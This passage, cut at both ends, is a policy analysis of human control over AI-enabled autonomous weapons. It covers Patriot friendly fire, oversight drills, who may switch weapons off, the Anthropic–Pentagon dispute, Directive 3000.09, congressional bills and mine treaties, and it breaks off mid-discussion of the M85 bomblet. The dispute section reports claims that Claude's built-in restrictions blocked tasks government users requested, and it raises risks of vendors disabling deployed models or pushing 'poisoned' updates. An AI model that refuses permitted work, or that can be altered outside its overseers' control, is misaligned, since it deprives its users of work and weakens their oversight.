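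Adding warnings is not enough to ensure that operators intervene in time. Kahn and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who ignored repeated alerts before a fatal crash in 2016, and an Air France crew in 2009 who received so many alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and controls, but the American regulator opened a new investigation four months later. A few specific warnings are therefore likely to be more useful than many general ones.

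Drills with hidden faults address automation bias more directly, because operators learn from experience that the machine can be wrong. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board recommended including "unbriefed surprises" in Patriot training. The Army added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But friendly-fire errors were still too common in a 2006 test of new software, and as of 2017 they still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

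This is weak evidence against drills, because the Army hadn't substantially lengthened its training and kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. It does suggest that drills based on the last accident prepare operators poorly for a different one. It would be better to introduce varied faults at random during ordinary shifts and count how many the operators stop. By the zero-failure rule, if they stopped 59 in a row, we could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of such faults.

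An army could use the same trials to set the maximum number of weapons per operator. It could start with one drone, add more until the operator stops a smaller share of faults than required, and then choose a lower number to allow for fatigue and jamming. A loitering munition could give the operator more time by circling once more before it attacks.

Most of these measures are easier to build in from the start. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on AI in warfare, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Commanders can still change the procedures, but doing so may make the weapon much less useful. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles in that campaign, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic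 missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and the restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more of them.

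## Who may switch a system off

Whoever can switch a weapon off has power over its use. The 2003 restriction on Patriot units, for example, gave the Air Force power over another service's weapon. Someone who can ground a brigade's drones to protect an ambulance can also ground them during a battle, by mistake or on purpose.

| Possible holder | What it is well placed to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
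| Operator | One attack, within seconds | Sees little beyond the screen |
| Commander | A unit's whole mission | May be reluctant to give up weapons during a battle |
| Defence ministry | Every unit with a faulty version | Slow, and far from the fighting |
| Software vendor | A fault that its own tests or other customers reveal | Is outside the chain of command |
| Exporting state | A fault that its own forces have found, or the use of captured weapons | Has its own foreign policy |
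| Ally | Attacks on its own troops | May not know the other army's plans |

Only the operator can act fast enough to abort a dive with 16 seconds left, so the operator shouldn't need anyone's permission. A ministry is better placed to ground a fleet, because it can compare reports from every brigade. An ally has a strong claim to be able to switch a system off when its own people are in danger, but it needs a working communications link to do so. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had poor communications even with its own headquarters, so an order from a British officer might not have arrived in time.

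Suppose all six holders could ground the fleet, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a real fault and a 1% chance per year of grounding the fleet wrongly. If any one can act alone, they catch 98% of real faults (1 − 0.5^6), but the chance of a wrongful grounding is about 6% a year. If two must agree, they catch 89%, and the chance of a wrongful grounding falls to about 0.15% a year. These figures assume that the holders judge independently, which they wouldn't if they all relied on the same faulty report. A two-person rule still makes sense for grounding a fleet, but not for aborting a dive.

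### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The vendor's power became a public issue in 2026 through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

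Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about what the military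 should do than about who could set the limits.

Under Secretary Emil Michael added a security argument in a memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had sought an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two restrictions. The memorandum also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this complaint to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. It is undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that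 use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

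The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and any new version had to pass tests by the Pentagon and cloud providers before it replaced the old one. The government's lawyers then shifted their argument to the danger of a "poisoned" update.

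On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covers only deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of contract terms.

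The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. Anthropic couldn't switch off a deployed model, but it could influence how the next one behaved. The same is true of every company that trains a model for the military, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms, so this influence doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was unusually dangerous. Lin also thought it inconsistent to call a company a threat days after threatening to compel its services as essential. That argument is weaker, because a military has most reason to worry about an untrustworthy supplier when it can't easily do without that supplier.

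On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

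### The memorandum's vendor clause

While the lawsuits were under way, the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy in its memorandum of 5 June. Section 2(c) requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary has the "capability" to block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system that American forces depend on. Michael Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, former Pentagon officials, said the dispute had clearly shaped the text (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

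| Action | Does the clause allow it? |
|---|---|
| An operator aborts a drone's dive | Yes |
| The Pentagon grounds every drone with a faulty model | Yes |
| The maker supplies a corrected model, which the Pentagon tests and approves | Yes |
| The maker remotely disables the drones on its own decision | No |
| The maker sends a stop command that works only if an official approves it | Probably |
| The maker's contract prohibits some lawful uses | Unclear |

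The fifth case depends on whether the words about knowledge and approval apply to all the listed actions or only to modification. If they apply only to modification, the maker is not allowed to have any means of disabling the system, even one that needs an official's consent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, supports the more permissive reading, since it prohibits disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

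The last case is closest to Anthropic's. Anthropic's usage policy was a promise by the customer that the company had no technical means to enforce, so it arguably gave Anthropic no "capability" to prevent anything. But the memorandum also tells agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Freedberg reads this as aimed at any company that tries to restrict government use of its AI. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

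The clause lets agencies comply "through contractual clauses or other means", but a contract can only forbid a vendor from switching a system off. Removing the vendor's ability to do so requires technical measures, such as running the model on government computers and giving only officials the keys that authorise updates. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can always turn them off.

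### The case for excluding the maker

The argument for the clause has three premises. The first is that forces depend on the system, so losing it during a battle could get people killed. This is true of only some systems, and it depends on whether the army has a substitute. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that it couldn't replace the model immediately.

The second premise is that a vendor doesn't answer to the chain of command. A general who wrongly grounds a fleet answers to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, but a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical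 supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

The third premise is that a remote disabling path is a vulnerability, because an enemy who breaks into the vendor's network could use it. The government's own stop path carries the same risk, so the premise supports having few paths and securing them well. A second path at a private company would still give the enemy another target.

These premises make a strong case against letting a vendor decide on its own to disable a weapon, but they don't rule out giving it some part in stopping one. The vendor may discover a fault first, since it tests its models and may sell similar ones to other customers. The maker of the Lohatla gun, for example, had reason to know about the weak pin before South Africa did. But a vendor that can't see how the military uses its model will miss faults that appear only in the field, unless the military reports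 them.

The Pentagon can test and install a new model without giving the maker a permanent connection, so the need for updates and recalls is a weaker argument for giving the maker access. Finding someone who can produce the new model is a harder problem. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights that let it modify military AI with or without the contractor. But it can do little with those rights if it lacks the training data or the engineers.

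The most serious objection to leaving the maker without a switch is that the government's internal checks may fail. A programme office could keep a dangerous drone in service because grounding it would be embarrassing or would weaken an offensive, and nobody outside the government could stop it. However, a company that earns money from the drone has its own reasons to ignore the danger, so it is a doubtful safeguard. An inspector who doesn't report to the programme and can ground the drone temporarily would address the problem more directly.

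### A duty to notify

A compromise would be to require the maker to warn the government and let officials decide what to do. If the maker of the loitering munition's image model found that smoke made it label ambulances as tanks, it would have to report this within, say, 24 hours. An office outside the drone programme would then decide whether to ground the fleet, restrict it to places without ambulances or keep using it, and would record its reasons. The memorandum's vendor clause contains no such duty, but American defence contracts have for years imposed a similar one, requiring companies to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours.

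Both the army and the maker should have a duty to report faults. The army would send the maker examples of the model's mistakes, with secret details removed where necessary, because otherwise the people best able to diagnose the fault might never hear of it. Companies might hide faults to avoid blame, but protecting them from penalties when they report promptly and penalizing concealment heavily would reduce this risk. They might also report every trivial problem to protect themselves, which a clear reporting threshold would reduce.

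Notification is too slow to stop a fault that is already causing wrong attacks. In the earlier example, 50 faulty drones made ten wrong attacks a minute, so even a one-hour delay would be disastrous. Operators and automatic limits would have to stop those drones. A duty to notify is more useful for faults the maker discovers before they cause harm, or while the drones are on the ground.

### Exported weapons

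The same three premises apply to a country that buys its weapons abroad. Its forces depend on those weapons, the exporting government is outside its chain of command, and hackers could target a remote switch. Yet the memorandum protects only systems that American forces depend on, so it doesn't stop the United States from keeping a switch in the drones it sells. It also names only companies and adversaries, which leaves out an allied government that supplies software to American forces, although the fact sheet's wording, "no entity, commercial or otherwise", would cover one.

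Nobody has published evidence for the best-known rumour of a remote off switch, that the United States can disable the F-35 fighters it has sold to European countries. Some Europeans feared this in March 2025, when the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. But the buyers depend on American spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If the United States withheld these, the aircraft would still fly at first but would gradually become less useful.

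Other kinds of control are better documented. In December 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing American officials, that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles. This was a limit built in before delivery, not a remote shutdown. In March 2025 the United States openly paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. Ukraine's weapons still worked, but its forces had less information about targets.

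A private company can have similar power. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk originally stated that Musk had switched off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea during a Ukrainian naval drone attack in 2022. Isaacson corrected the account after Musk replied that the service had never been active there and that SpaceX had refused a request to turn it on. The difference matters for judging Musk's conduct, but in both accounts the drones lacked a connection because of a company's decision.

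An exporter does have one good reason to want a switch: an enemy may capture the weapons. Islamic State seized large amounts of American equipment from the Iraqi army in 2014. A drone could require a new code every 90 days, so that a stolen one would eventually stop working. But if the exporter issues the codes, it can also disable the buyer's whole fleet by withholding them. If the buyer's ministry issues them, the exporter cannot do this, and stolen drones still stop working unless the enemy also captures the ministry.

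Buyers that want to keep control of their weapons need more than a promise that there is no kill switch. They should ask for local copies of the software, the right and the means to retrain the model, and their own keys for stopping the weapons and approving updates. They should also require the exporter to warn them of faults, so that they know when to stop the weapons.

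## United States rules and how firmly they bind

The American rules on testing autonomous weapons, keeping them within limits and deactivating them come mainly from Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense order that Congress has never passed into law. Officers and officials have to follow it, but the department's leaders can change or cancel it without a vote in Congress. If a faulty drone attacked an ambulance, the victims' families probably couldn't sue the Pentagon for ignoring the directive, because internal orders generally give outsiders no rights.

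The law of war applies with or without the directive. Cancelling the directive wouldn't make it legal to attack an ambulance, but it would remove some of the checks that might prevent such an attack.

### Exemptions, exclusions and the waiver

The directive's two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, don't apply to every weapon. Four groups are exempt:

| Exempt group | Example |
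|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | A munition whose operator selects each tank |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, and target only objects | A warship's gun that shoots down missiles |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, and target only objects | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones |
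| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars |

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. But it could also cover a new system with the Patriot's role when that system defends a base, because a crew supervises it and it targets missiles. The Patriot killed three allied airmen in 2003 after misidentifying their aircraft as missiles, so a weapon meant to attack only objects can still kill people.

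The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably matters more, because it depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. If a company builds a loitering munition that can select its own targets, and the army switches that function off in the settings, the munition counts as semi-autonomous and needs neither review. If the army later wants to switch the function on, the munition should go through both reviews first, but by then the army may own thousands of them and be reluctant to wait.

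The directive excludes some systems, including cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Excluding unguided bombs is reasonable because they don't select targets. It's harder to justify excluding a mine that uses a learned model to decide which vehicles to destroy, or software that spreads through an enemy's network and chooses which computers to disable. These weapons are subject to other rules but not to the directive's testing requirements.

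The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", although the weapon still needs a legal review. The directive doesn't define urgent need. Officials can most easily claim it during a war, when weapons are also most likely to face conditions they weren't tested in. A waiver may still be the right choice if the weapon could save a surrounded brigade. Waivers would be safer if each one covered a single version of the weapon and expired after a few months.

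There appears to be no public list of the weapons that have passed the Pentagon's reviews, failed them or received a waiver, but Congress gets more information. A law of December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and a law of December 2024 requires it to report regularly until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

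### The overdue rewrite

The White House memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the 2023 clauses on testing, human judgment and deactivation have changed. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the new text without publishing it. If it did issue the text, the defence committees should have received a notice by now.

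The memorandum also ordered yearly reviews of the directive. These could improve it, since about ten years passed between the first edition and the second, but they give officials who want faster fielding a regular opportunity to remove a safeguard.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised this concern a week after the memorandum. In a letter to Pete Hegseth released by Senator Gallego's office (2026), the senator warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The letter asked six questions, which cover:

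- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that starts with a recommendation from decision-support software
- whether the Pentagon has assessed if adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to allied territory
- how it balances rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate the weapons
- what protects civilians in countries that host American forces
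- whether and how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory
- which staff work on preventing civilian harm from these systems, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has any of its own

The second and third questions point to a risk that most of the debate overlooks. An enemy who can fool a drone could use that ability to protect its tanks, but it could also make the drone attack a village in an allied country, in the hope that the ally will then close its bases to American forces. Even a commander who cares only about winning therefore has reason to test drones against deception.

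Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon replied.

The Pentagon may also have revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role in choosing targets. Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives state funding, reported the change on 26 June (*Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026)). The report is second-hand and credits Bloomberg, which had examined internal documents. Its summary is milder than its headline, which means "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars". A larger role could just mean that software ranks more targets for people to approve.

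If the report is accurate, the change could matter more for software like Maven than a new version of Directive 3000.09 would, because the directive is usually read to exclude decision-support software. Doctrine tells staff how to plan and carry out operations, but it binds less firmly than a directive because commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

### The Senate committee's proposed law

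In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists one section on human oversight of the use of force and another on policy for autonomous weapons and AI.

The proposal had support from both parties. Liang reports that it largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. It also takes substantial parts from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, which contains the record-keeping duties described earlier. The committee wasn't trying to prohibit autonomous weapons. In its text, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and another section covers using AI agents "at scale and speed".

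| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Kelly's bill | Senate committee's text, as Liang describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Both |
| Supervision | Required only for some uses | Operators can supervise during the mission* | Operators can supervise |
| Stopping an attack | The weapon must stop or ask the operator if it can't keep within its limits; operators need clear deactivation procedures | Commanders or operators can intervene or terminate* | Methods for intervention or termination |
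| Manual control | No general rule | Fail-safe manual control when the system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack* | Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control |
| Operator information | Controls that show the system's status | Enough about status and "decision logic" to understand and control the system | Adequate monitoring data |
| Approval | Senior officials review weapons that aren't exempt | The Pentagon's test director certifies weapons that can attack without supervision | The directive's review process becomes law |

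*Only "when appropriate given system design".

Turning the reviews into law would prevent the Pentagon from dropping them on its own, but it could also make their weaknesses permanent. If Congress copied the four exemptions and the undefined waiver into the law, a later Deputy Secretary could still order stricter reviews but would also have the support of Congress for using the loopholes.

The committee's text contains one absolute rule, which prohibits using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The text does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

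Kelly's U.S. Senate bill is stricter than the directive in several ways. Any weapon "capable of" selecting and engaging targets without supervision would need the test director's certification, so the loitering munition would need it even if the army had switched off target selection. Before certification, an independent team would have to attack the weapon's weaknesses under realistic jamming, spoofing and loss of communications. The director would also have to verify that the military retests after "any significant software update or change in operational environment". This would cover a brigade that moves its drones from the desert to a city without modifying them, which the directive's rule on modified weapons may not cover.

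The bill has no waiver for urgent need, so troops under attack couldn't receive an uncertified weapon. It would also require the Pentagon to publish, within 18 months, its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, in unclassified form as far as practicable. Operators would have to pass regular assessments in identifying and engaging targets manually, so that they could carry on with other weapons if the autonomous ones became unreliable.

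### "When appropriate given system design"

Kelly's bill attaches this phrase to supervision, intervention and manual control, but not to the information that operators receive. All of these duties also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Liang's summary of the committee's text includes neither qualifier, so it is unclear whether the committee kept them.

Some qualifier is necessary because a missile that reaches its target in 20 seconds may leave no time for anyone to intervene, and a law that required an abort button on every weapon would ban many missiles that armies have used for decades. The duty to provide manual control under jamming is even harder to meet. Nobody can manually control a distant drone if the enemy has jammed its only radio link. Designers can at most give the drone a safe rule to follow when it loses the link.

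But the phrase is circular, because the law is supposed to influence the design, yet the design determines whether the duty applies. For example, a manufacturer might leave the radio receiver out of a munition that can search for two hours, to save $500 on each one, and then argue that intervention isn't "appropriate" for a munition without a receiver. Under a stricter reading, the test would be whether it was appropriate to leave the receiver out. That reading is better, since otherwise a company could escape the duty by ignoring it when designing the weapon, but the bill doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

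The test director's certification might not solve this. The director would have to certify that the weapon allows for "ultimate human responsibility", but the bill's definition of that term contains the same phrase about system design. The definition also refers to the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force. An official could read "or" to mean that watching is enough, and a munition that sends video to an operator who cannot stop it might then pass.

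Congress could fix this by requiring every weapon to have a way to stop it, unless the programme shows that one isn't feasible. An official outside the programme would have to agree, and the weapon would need tighter limits on time and area to compensate. The 20-second missile would easily qualify for an exception, but the two-hour munition wouldn't, because adding a receiver is feasible and saving $500 is a poor reason to leave it out.

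### The House version and the compromise

The House proposals treat AI mainly as software that the Pentagon has to buy, update and repair. They include procedures for rapid fielding after "material changes", a registry of software versions and a programme to track AI incidents. According to the Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, the wider bill is meant to help the services "innovate and field capabilities faster" while Congress keeps its oversight. The AI measures could help engineers find and fix a faulty model, but they don't require anyone to be able to stop a weapon during an attack.

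The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 14 July a motion to end debate on whether to take up the Senate's version had failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Negotiators therefore combined the House's bill with a Senate text that had passed only in committee, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December.

The compromise defense bill is not yet law. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported its release on 9 December, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it by then. Both have to pass it before it goes to the president.

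It is also uncertain whether the Senate's rules on human oversight survived the negotiations. The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps, at least in name, the Senate committee's sections on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes and on testing low-cost weapons. It drops the committee's plan to rename the Department of Defense the Department of War. The human-oversight rules don't appear in its sections on procurement and research, but this proves little, because the committee had put them in a later part of its bill.

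### Who would enforce the rules

The Senate committee's text would make the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge weapons tests independently of the programmes being tested. The effectiveness of the requirement would depend on the office's capacity to do this work.

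The office has been shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress sets the amount in separate spending bills, so the cut may not happen in full. The compromise defence bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which suggests lawmakers are still interested in its work.

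As a rough estimate, if half of the office's 46 staff worked on autonomous weapons in teams of four, and each certification took a team six months, its five teams could finish ten certifications a year. If engineers updated a single munition every week and one update in four was significant, that munition alone would need 13 retests a year. The office would have to let the services run most of the tests and only check their results, or it would delay urgent repairs. Such delays would be especially harmful under Kelly's bill, which has no waiver.

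The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up an organisation to use more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, would lead it. The command is partly meant to address a procurement system that can't keep up with technological change (Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). On 30 November, officials set near-term deadlines for the command in an internal memo, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

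The Senate committee had proposed its own Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command in June. Liang says its responsibilities would include joint training, doctrine and the use of the weapons in operations. The Army and the Navy ran Patriot and Aegis very differently, and a single command could improve safety by spreading the better methods and keeping experienced operators in their jobs for longer.

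The danger is that the same command might be responsible both for fielding weapons quickly and for deciding whether they are ready. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, describes the Senate command's head as the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The services already run many of their own operational tests under the oversight of the test director's office, so this arrangement wouldn't be unusual if PolicyRisk is correct, but it would make that office more important. A commander whose success depends on fielding thousands of drones has a reason to interpret their test results generously, and the office's 46 people may not be enough to notice.

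### Should Congress replace the directive with a law?

The main argument for a law is that it would last. A president can order a new directive within 90 days, whereas changing a law requires both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues for including guardrails in this year's defence bill. Informal oversight also seems unreliable at the moment, given the year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon that Field (2026) describes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

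Supporters of flexible policy reply that a law also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Congress required manual control during jamming and this proved impossible for most drones, the army might have to wait for another bill before it could use them, whereas officials can correct a directive as soon as they notice the problem.

Congress may be slower than the Pentagon to change a rule, but the difference is smaller than it seems. The Pentagon left the first edition of the directive in place from November 2012 to January 2023. Congress passed a defence bill every year in between, so it had at least ten chances to correct a bad rule before the Pentagon finished its revision. Lawmakers could also let the Deputy Secretary waive a rule in an emergency, as long as the waiver expired and Congress heard about it within days.

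A second argument for a law comes from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon now wants AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their products. An autonomous weapon that breaks the directive isn't necessarily unlawful, and the Pentagon can change the directive. But if Congress prohibited a use, a contract for "any lawful use" wouldn't cover it. Elected representatives would then set the limit for every supplier, which answers the Pentagon's objection that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may do.

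The hardest objection to answer is that weapons vary too much for one rule. That is why the directive asks only for "appropriate" human judgment and Kelly's bill refers to system design. A law as vague as the directive might add little protection while making it look as if Congress had solved the problem.

Vagueness is less of a problem for rules about procedure. Congress could specify who reviews a weapon, how long a waiver lasts, what the Pentagon must report and who must approve a weapon that nobody can stop. Those rules suit both missiles and loitering munitions. The acceptable error rate and the number of drones per operator depend on the weapon and the mission, so the Pentagon should set them, supervised by a test office with enough staff to object.

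Even if Congress passed a law, the Pentagon might not follow it. American courts are usually reluctant to interfere in military decisions, and an administration can weaken an institution that a law protects. Hegseth couldn't abolish the test office without Congress, for example, but he could order its staff cut by half.

Congress's most practical tool is its control of funding. The Senate committee's bill, for example, would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel funds until lawmakers receive a briefing about a laboratory project. Congress could likewise restrict travel funds for the Pentagon's leaders until it receives the updated directive and the waiver reports.

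## International rules, from self-neutralising mines to the Geneva talks

Even a strict American law would bind only American forces, and no treaty yet requires people to be able to stop an AI-capable weapon. But states have agreed since 1907 that some simpler weapons must become harmless on their own. Those rules are the closest precedent for an international duty to deactivate weapons, and one of them has been tested in a war.

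### Weapons that must become harmless

The 1907 Hague Convention on automatic contact mines, which are sea mines that explode when a ship touches them, requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target.

The first of these is in effect a lost-link rule. The countdown starts when human control ends, and the mine becomes safe without anyone sending it a command. A loitering munition that followed the same rule would disarm itself within an hour of losing its radio link, but it could still attack an ambulance during that hour.

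The convention applied only if every country in a war had joined it, and Russia, for example, had not. It also covered only contact mines, so, read literally, it left out the magnetic mines that Germany laid in 1939, which detect a ship's hull from a distance. A modern rule written for "image recognition" could go out of date in the same way.

The amended mines protocol of 1996 is much more precise. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which 128 member states are now discussing autonomous weapons. The protocol sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

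If the two mechanisms fail independently, the share of mines still live is the product of their failure rates:

0.10 × q ≤ 0.001, so q ≤ 0.01.

The back-up may therefore fail in at most 1% of the mines that do not destroy themselves. Out of 10,000 mines, 1,000 would fail to destroy themselves, and ten of those would still be live after 120 days.

Using two mechanisms also makes the standard easier to test. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one mine in 1,000 fails, testers would need to test 2,995 mines without a failure. Testing the mechanisms separately would take 328 mines, 29 for the 10% limit and 299 for the 1% limit. The combined confidence would fall to about 90%, because either test could give a wrong result, and the smaller number is enough only if the two mechanisms fail independently. If a tenth of the faults that stop a mine from destroying itself also disabled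 the back-up, about 11 mines in 1,000 would stay live (0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011). A battery is a good back-up because a mine that needs electricity to explode can't do so once the battery is flat, whatever went wrong with the other mechanism.

The protocol also requires traceability. Armies must record the area, number and type of the mines they scatter, when they laid them and when the mines should destroy themselves. Manufacturers must mark each new mine with its country of origin, production date and serial or lot number. The shutdown requirements are weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need shutdown mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", a qualifier much like the ones in Senator Kelly's bill.

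Many states considered even these limits too permissive. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 prohibits its members from using any anti-personnel mine, including those that destroy themselves.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts a munition that meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The convention doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Experience with an Israeli bomblet had given negotiators good reason to distrust such percentages, so they chose features that an inspector can see over a rate that a manufacturer has to demonstrate.

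### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is an artillery bomblet, and one version has a fuse meant to destroy it if it doesn't explode on impact. Its manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, advertised a rate of 0.06% for hazardous duds, which are bomblets that fail to explode but still could. At that rate, 34 artillery shells carrying 49 bomblets each would leave about one hazardous dud.

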